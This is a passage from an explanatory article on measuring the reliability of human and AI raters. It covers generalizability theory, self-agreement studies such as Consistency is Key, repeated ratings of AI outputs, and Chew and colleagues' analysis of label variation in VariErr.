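relative error = 30 ÷ k + 20 ÷ (k × m)

absolute error = 25 ÷ k + 30 ÷ k + 20 ÷ (k × m)

reliability = 50 ÷ (50 + error)

Relative error includes only what can change the order of the explanations. Absolute error also includes severity.

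| Design | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One rater, four times | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Two raters, twice each | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Four raters, once each | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The last three designs all use four ratings per explanation, and the one with four different raters gives the best average. Repeat ratings from the same rater reduce only the noise, while ratings from new raters also average out severity and stable disagreement. A developer should therefore collect repeats for a sample of outputs, to learn what the disagreement consists of, and spend the rest of the budget on more raters.

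If the developer instead wants to know Ruth's own view, perhaps to train a model that writes for her, her stable differences from other raters are part of what the ratings should measure. Leaving severity aside, two ratings from Ruth have a reliability of 80 ÷ (80 + 20 ÷ 2) = 0.89, and a rating from Jonas would add nothing.

Reliability also depends on whether the raters represent a larger group. In *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, a facet is *random* if the researcher wants to generalize beyond the conditions in the study and *fixed* if not. Suppose two editors each score every explanation once. If they represent readers in general, the reliability of their average for ranking is 50 ÷ (50 + 15 + 10) = 0.67. If they alone decide the house style, their stable differences count as signal, and the reliability of the same scores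 is 65 ÷ (65 + 10) = 0.87.

Ratings can depend on the session in which they are given. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, people rated artworks and faces in two sessions, and the analysis included one term for the session and another for how each person changed between sessions. A developer could use these terms to distinguish a drift that affects all raters from one rater becoming more lenient, and to separate both from random errors.

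The same method works for automatic judges, with prompts, models and repeated runs as the facets. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to human and AI raters of a Chinese language exam. It also cites earlier work on essay-scoring software in which struggling writers needed more tasks or ratings than other pupils for their scores to be reliable enough. A reliability figure for a whole group can therefore be too high for some of its members.

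None of this shows that the ratings are valid, so *How many prompts, models, and runs?* also recommends comparing AI ratings with those of trained people and testing separately for bias.

### How often raters repeat their own labels

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. They then had sixteen crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, and label the same texts again two weeks later. Earlier raters had disagreed about all of these texts.

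| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Two people disagreed on 33.3% of labels, and one person disagreed with themself on 25.8% when labeling the same items again. So people's own inconsistency could account for about three quarters of the disagreement between them. The remaining 7.5 percentage points reflect stable differences between people. Someone who saw only the 33.3% could easily have mistaken all of it for differences of opinion.

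The gap was wider for the question of whether one statement follows from another, which researchers often treat as objective, than for any other question, including offensiveness. The figures probably understate how consistent people are on ordinary texts, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose difficult ones. But 14 of the 30 people who began the first task didn't finish the study, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left.

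### Repeated ratings of AI outputs

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers to their own questions, where one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

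Weak preferences may well be less stable, but with so few pairs, the difference between those two rates could be due to chance. Some of the changes may also have been small, because answering "about the same" the second time counted as a failure to repeat. In response, the paper used only strong preferences to test its model of what people prefer.

That model predicted 72.8% of these choices correctly, and it may have more room for improvement than people's 73.9% agreement with their own earlier choices suggests. Self-agreement compares two noisy choices with each other, so it can be lower than the accuracy a model could reach. Ignoring ties, someone who picks the answer they usually prefer 85% of the time will make the same choice twice in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs, while a perfect model of that person's preferences would be right 85% of the time.

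The quality being rated matters too. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026), two professionals, one for Italian and one for German, rated descriptions of film scenes written for blind and low-vision viewers by two AI systems and by human describers. Each professional rated some scenes twice without knowing who had written the descriptions.

| Rating | Cohen's kappa with own earlier rating |
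|---|---|
| Overall quality, one to five stars | 0.72 Italian, 0.80 German |
| English wording | 0.66–0.74 |
| Ungrammatical or not fluent | 0.56–0.72 |
| Bad description of a character | 0.29 |
| Gap in the context | 0.04 |

The figures for overall quality are high partly because the descriptions differed so much. In German, those written by people averaged 4.1 stars, while those by the AI systems averaged 2.4 and 2.0. Texts this different are easy to rate the same way twice. The professionals might have been much less consistent if all the descriptions had come from one system.

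Repeating the ratings also couldn't show whether the Italian descriptions were worse. The Italian professional marked more errors and never gave five stars, even to descriptions written by people. With only one rater per language, this could reflect a stricter rater or a real difference in quality. Rios and colleagues note that the gap between languages was larger for relatively objective language errors, which suggests that the AI systems did have more trouble with Italian.

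In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning, 18 for form and 16 overall, and were never more than one point off. Different people agreed less about meaning, where their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.445, than about form, where it was 0.688. People may therefore have had stable but different ideas of what makes two texts mean the same thing. Exact matches and correlations are on different scales, so we can't subtract one from the other to measure how much of the disagreement comes from these stable differences.

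Automatic judges don't always give the same verdict on the same item either. When Haldar and Hockenmaier ran Qwen 3 three times on the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench, it gave the same verdict every time in only 61.3% of cases, and it was the most consistent model they tried on that test. Newer judges may be more consistent, and a developer can check this cheaply by running the judge again on the same items.

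### Memory and changes of mind

Memory can make raters look more consistent than they are. If Ruth remembers giving B a 4, she may enter a 4 again without rereading B. She then repeats any mistake in her first score, and the analysis counts it as stable disagreement.

Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed found that raters became less consistent as the time between ratings of the same item grew. One compared gaps of a few minutes with gaps of up to a few days, and the other compared gaps of one week, two weeks and a month. Fading memory would produce this pattern, but so would raters changing their minds. Many projects repeat items within the same session.

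Memory may have little effect on repeated ratings when people are rating quick impressions. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* estimated this effect for images. Correcting for it raised the estimated standard deviation of a person's ratings by only 0.09, which the paper describes as negligible. Memory could have a larger effect on ratings of explanations, because a rater who once noticed the false sentence about air is likely to remember it.

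Changes of mind cause the opposite problem. If Ruth reads ten more explanations that use marbles and gets tired of the comparison, she may lower her 4 to a 3. The analysis will count the change as noise, even though each score was her real opinion when she gave it.

Raters can agree more with each other than with their own earlier scores. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored how subjective texts were, and later scored 250 of them again. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than the correlation between either person's new and old scores. That can't happen in the simple model, where a rater's scores correlate at least as strongly with their own earlier scores as with anyone else's.

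The two raters may have learned to use the scale in the same way. But the project had picked the 250 texts partly because their first scores were far apart, in some cases by more than 50 points. Gaps that large often involve an accidental high or low score, and a second score will tend to be closer to what the rater would usually give, even if nobody has changed their mind. Developers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which outputs to rate again. They can also hide the earlier scores, mix the repeats with new work and wait at least a few weeks.

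Apparent noise may also have a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, three times over several months. The expert, who had invented the labels, put the boundaries in similar places each time but often changed the labels (kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the expert often used the same label one step earlier or later. Because the study had only one expert, it can't show how common this is.

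### Errors that repeat

Omar will give B a 5 every time because he keeps believing in the trapped air. The analysis therefore counts his score as stable disagreement, along with Jonas's 2 and Ruth's 4, even though his is an error. The South raters' mistake would be even harder to find, because if they all miss the sentence about air again, the analysis will count their high scores as part of B's shared value.

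Repeat ratings separate lasting variation from temporary variation. Lasting variation can include errors, and the developer still needs known answers or other evidence to find them. So the 50%, 30% and 20% in the first example aren't shares of truth, opinion and error.

### Chew and colleagues' framework

The noise and the stable differences can each have several causes. Chew and colleagues name four sources of variation in labels:

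| Symbol | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| βⱼ | Difficulty of item j | B's false sentence is easy to miss |
| ρᵢ | Rater i's tendency across items | Ines reads quickly and misses a lot |
| σᵢⱼₜ | Passing noise on occasion t | Jonas is tired that afternoon |
| δᵢⱼ | Rater i's interpretation of item j | Ruth values the marbles in B |

In the shared-truth version, each item has one true label, μⱼ, and a rater's tendency to give it is

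μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

A logistic curve, like the one in the Rasch model, turns this tendency into a probability. The individual-truth version adds δᵢⱼ to μⱼ, so Ruth makes an error only when her label differs from her own considered view.

Difficulty and interpretation can look alike. One of Chew and colleagues' examples, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk. Two raters might each stick to one reading, which would be interpretation, or each might switch between readings, in which case the item is ambiguous.

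### Results from VariErr

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on VariErr, in which four people labelled 500 pairs of statements and later judged everyone's reasons for their labels. For the shared-truth analysis, they assumed the correct label was the one whose reasons had been accepted most often. For the individual-truth analysis, they counted a label as an error if the rater later rejected their own reason for it.

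The models give a standard deviation for each source, in logits. Converting these into error rates makes them easier to compare:

| Version | Source | Standard deviation | Error rate one deviation below average | Average | One deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared truth | Items | 0.74 | 9% | 18% | 32% |
| Shared truth | Raters | 0.30 | 14% | 18% | 23% |
| Shared truth | Trials | 0.22 | 15% | 18% | 22% |
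| Individual truth | Items | 0.05 | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Individual truth | Raters | 1.19 | 2% | 7% | 21% |

Errors depended mostly on the item under shared truth and almost entirely on the rater under individual truth. Chew and colleagues take the second result as a sign that raters' stable tendencies, rather than difficult items, caused most of the disagreement.

The 1.19 is not enough to support that conclusion. It shows that some raters withdrew their own labels far more often than others, but those raters may have been careless in the first round or strict in the second, and neither habit is a personal interpretation of the statements. The estimate also comes from only four people. Even if we knew each one's tendency exactly, a standard deviation of 1.19 among them would be compatible with anything from about 0.7 to 4.4 among raters in general.

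The 0.22 for trials is weak evidence of passing noise, such as a rater's tiredness, because it reflects a change in the definition of error. Chew and colleagues coded each label twice rather than collecting two ratings. The first code marked a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, and the second also considered whether the rater still accepted the reason. Under the second code, a label that differed from the consensus counted as correct if its rater had withdrawn it.

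The effect of ambiguity is also partly a result of how ambiguity was defined. Under shared truth, the odds of error were nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items, while features of the text such as sentence length explained almost nothing. But an item counted as ambiguous if the raters had accepted more than one label for it. Only one of those labels could be the consensus, so at least one rater's label was very likely to count as an error.

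Under individual truth, the odds of error were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues suggest that raters saw their own choices on these items as coherent even when others disagreed. The definition of ambiguity could also produce this result, since an item counts as ambiguous only if several labels remained after the second round. Because the measure comes from the labels, it can't show that ambiguity caused the errors. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that it comes from the labels and call it descriptive.

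### A test of which version fits

Chew and colleagues also propose a diagnostic for choosing between the two versions. It estimates what affects the chance that one rater accepts another's reason for a label. A shared truth is plausible if the item matters far more than anything else, while individual truths fit better if the item matters much less than who gave the label and which two raters are involved.

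| Source | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| The rater who accepts or rejects the reason | 1.08 |
| The item | 0.97 |
| The particular pair of raters | 0.48 |
| The rater who gave the label | 0.13 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the results point towards individual truths, especially because some pairs of raters accepted each other's reasons more than other pairs did. The result looks mixed by their own criteria. The standard deviation for items was about twice that for pairs, so items accounted for about four times as much variance. The largest source of variance was how readily each rater accepted anyone's reasons, a kind of leniency. Differences in leniency may also explain the 1.19, since a strict rater would reject more of their own reasons too.

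The figure for pairs has several possible explanations. Four of the 16 pairs were raters judging their own reasons, and they may have been more lenient with those. Chew and colleagues add that two raters might agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. The diagnostic also has no term for how one rater interprets one item (δᵢⱼ). Estimating it would require the same people to label the same items again.

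Other evidence does suggest that these four raters had stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that they used the labels in different proportions and wrote their reasons differently, such as in how often they quoted the text. The differences between Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers were also most stable on this kind of task. VariErr shows how to apply the framework, but it doesn't establish which version of truth is right for the task.

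### From pattern to cause

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest comparing self-agreement with agreement between people to find the cause of a disagreement. If raters repeat their own labels but differ from each other, they probably hold different views. If they differ from each other and also change their own labels, the item may be ambiguous or the raters careless.

Their test didn't support this idea. Two researchers read the texts and marked each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and a third helped settle their differences. These labels didn't predict how consistent the crowdworkers had been. The labels may be at fault, because the two researchers' initial agreement was low, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Until someone runs a better test, researchers can use a pattern of variance to decide which cause to check first, but not to confirm it.

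| Pattern | Likeliest cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree, and most variance is between outputs | A shared standard, although a shared mistake looks the same | Plant known errors, or ask a second panel |
| Some raters score everything lower | Severity or a higher standard | Ask them what each score means, using the same outputs |
| Raters differ over particular outputs but repeat their own scores | Genuine disagreement or a firmly held false belief | Ask for reasons and check any facts in them |
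| A few raters often fail to repeat their own scores | Carelessness or no real opinion | Give them easy gold items, and let raters say they have no opinion |
| Most raters fail to repeat their scores for the same outputs | Unclear instructions, missing information or a close call | Clarify the task and allow ties |
| Everyone's scores move in the same direction over time | Drift | Mix earlier outputs into new batches |
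| Raters agree more with each other in round two than with their own first scores | Learning between rounds, or outputs chosen because raters disagreed | Repeat the test with randomly chosen outputs |
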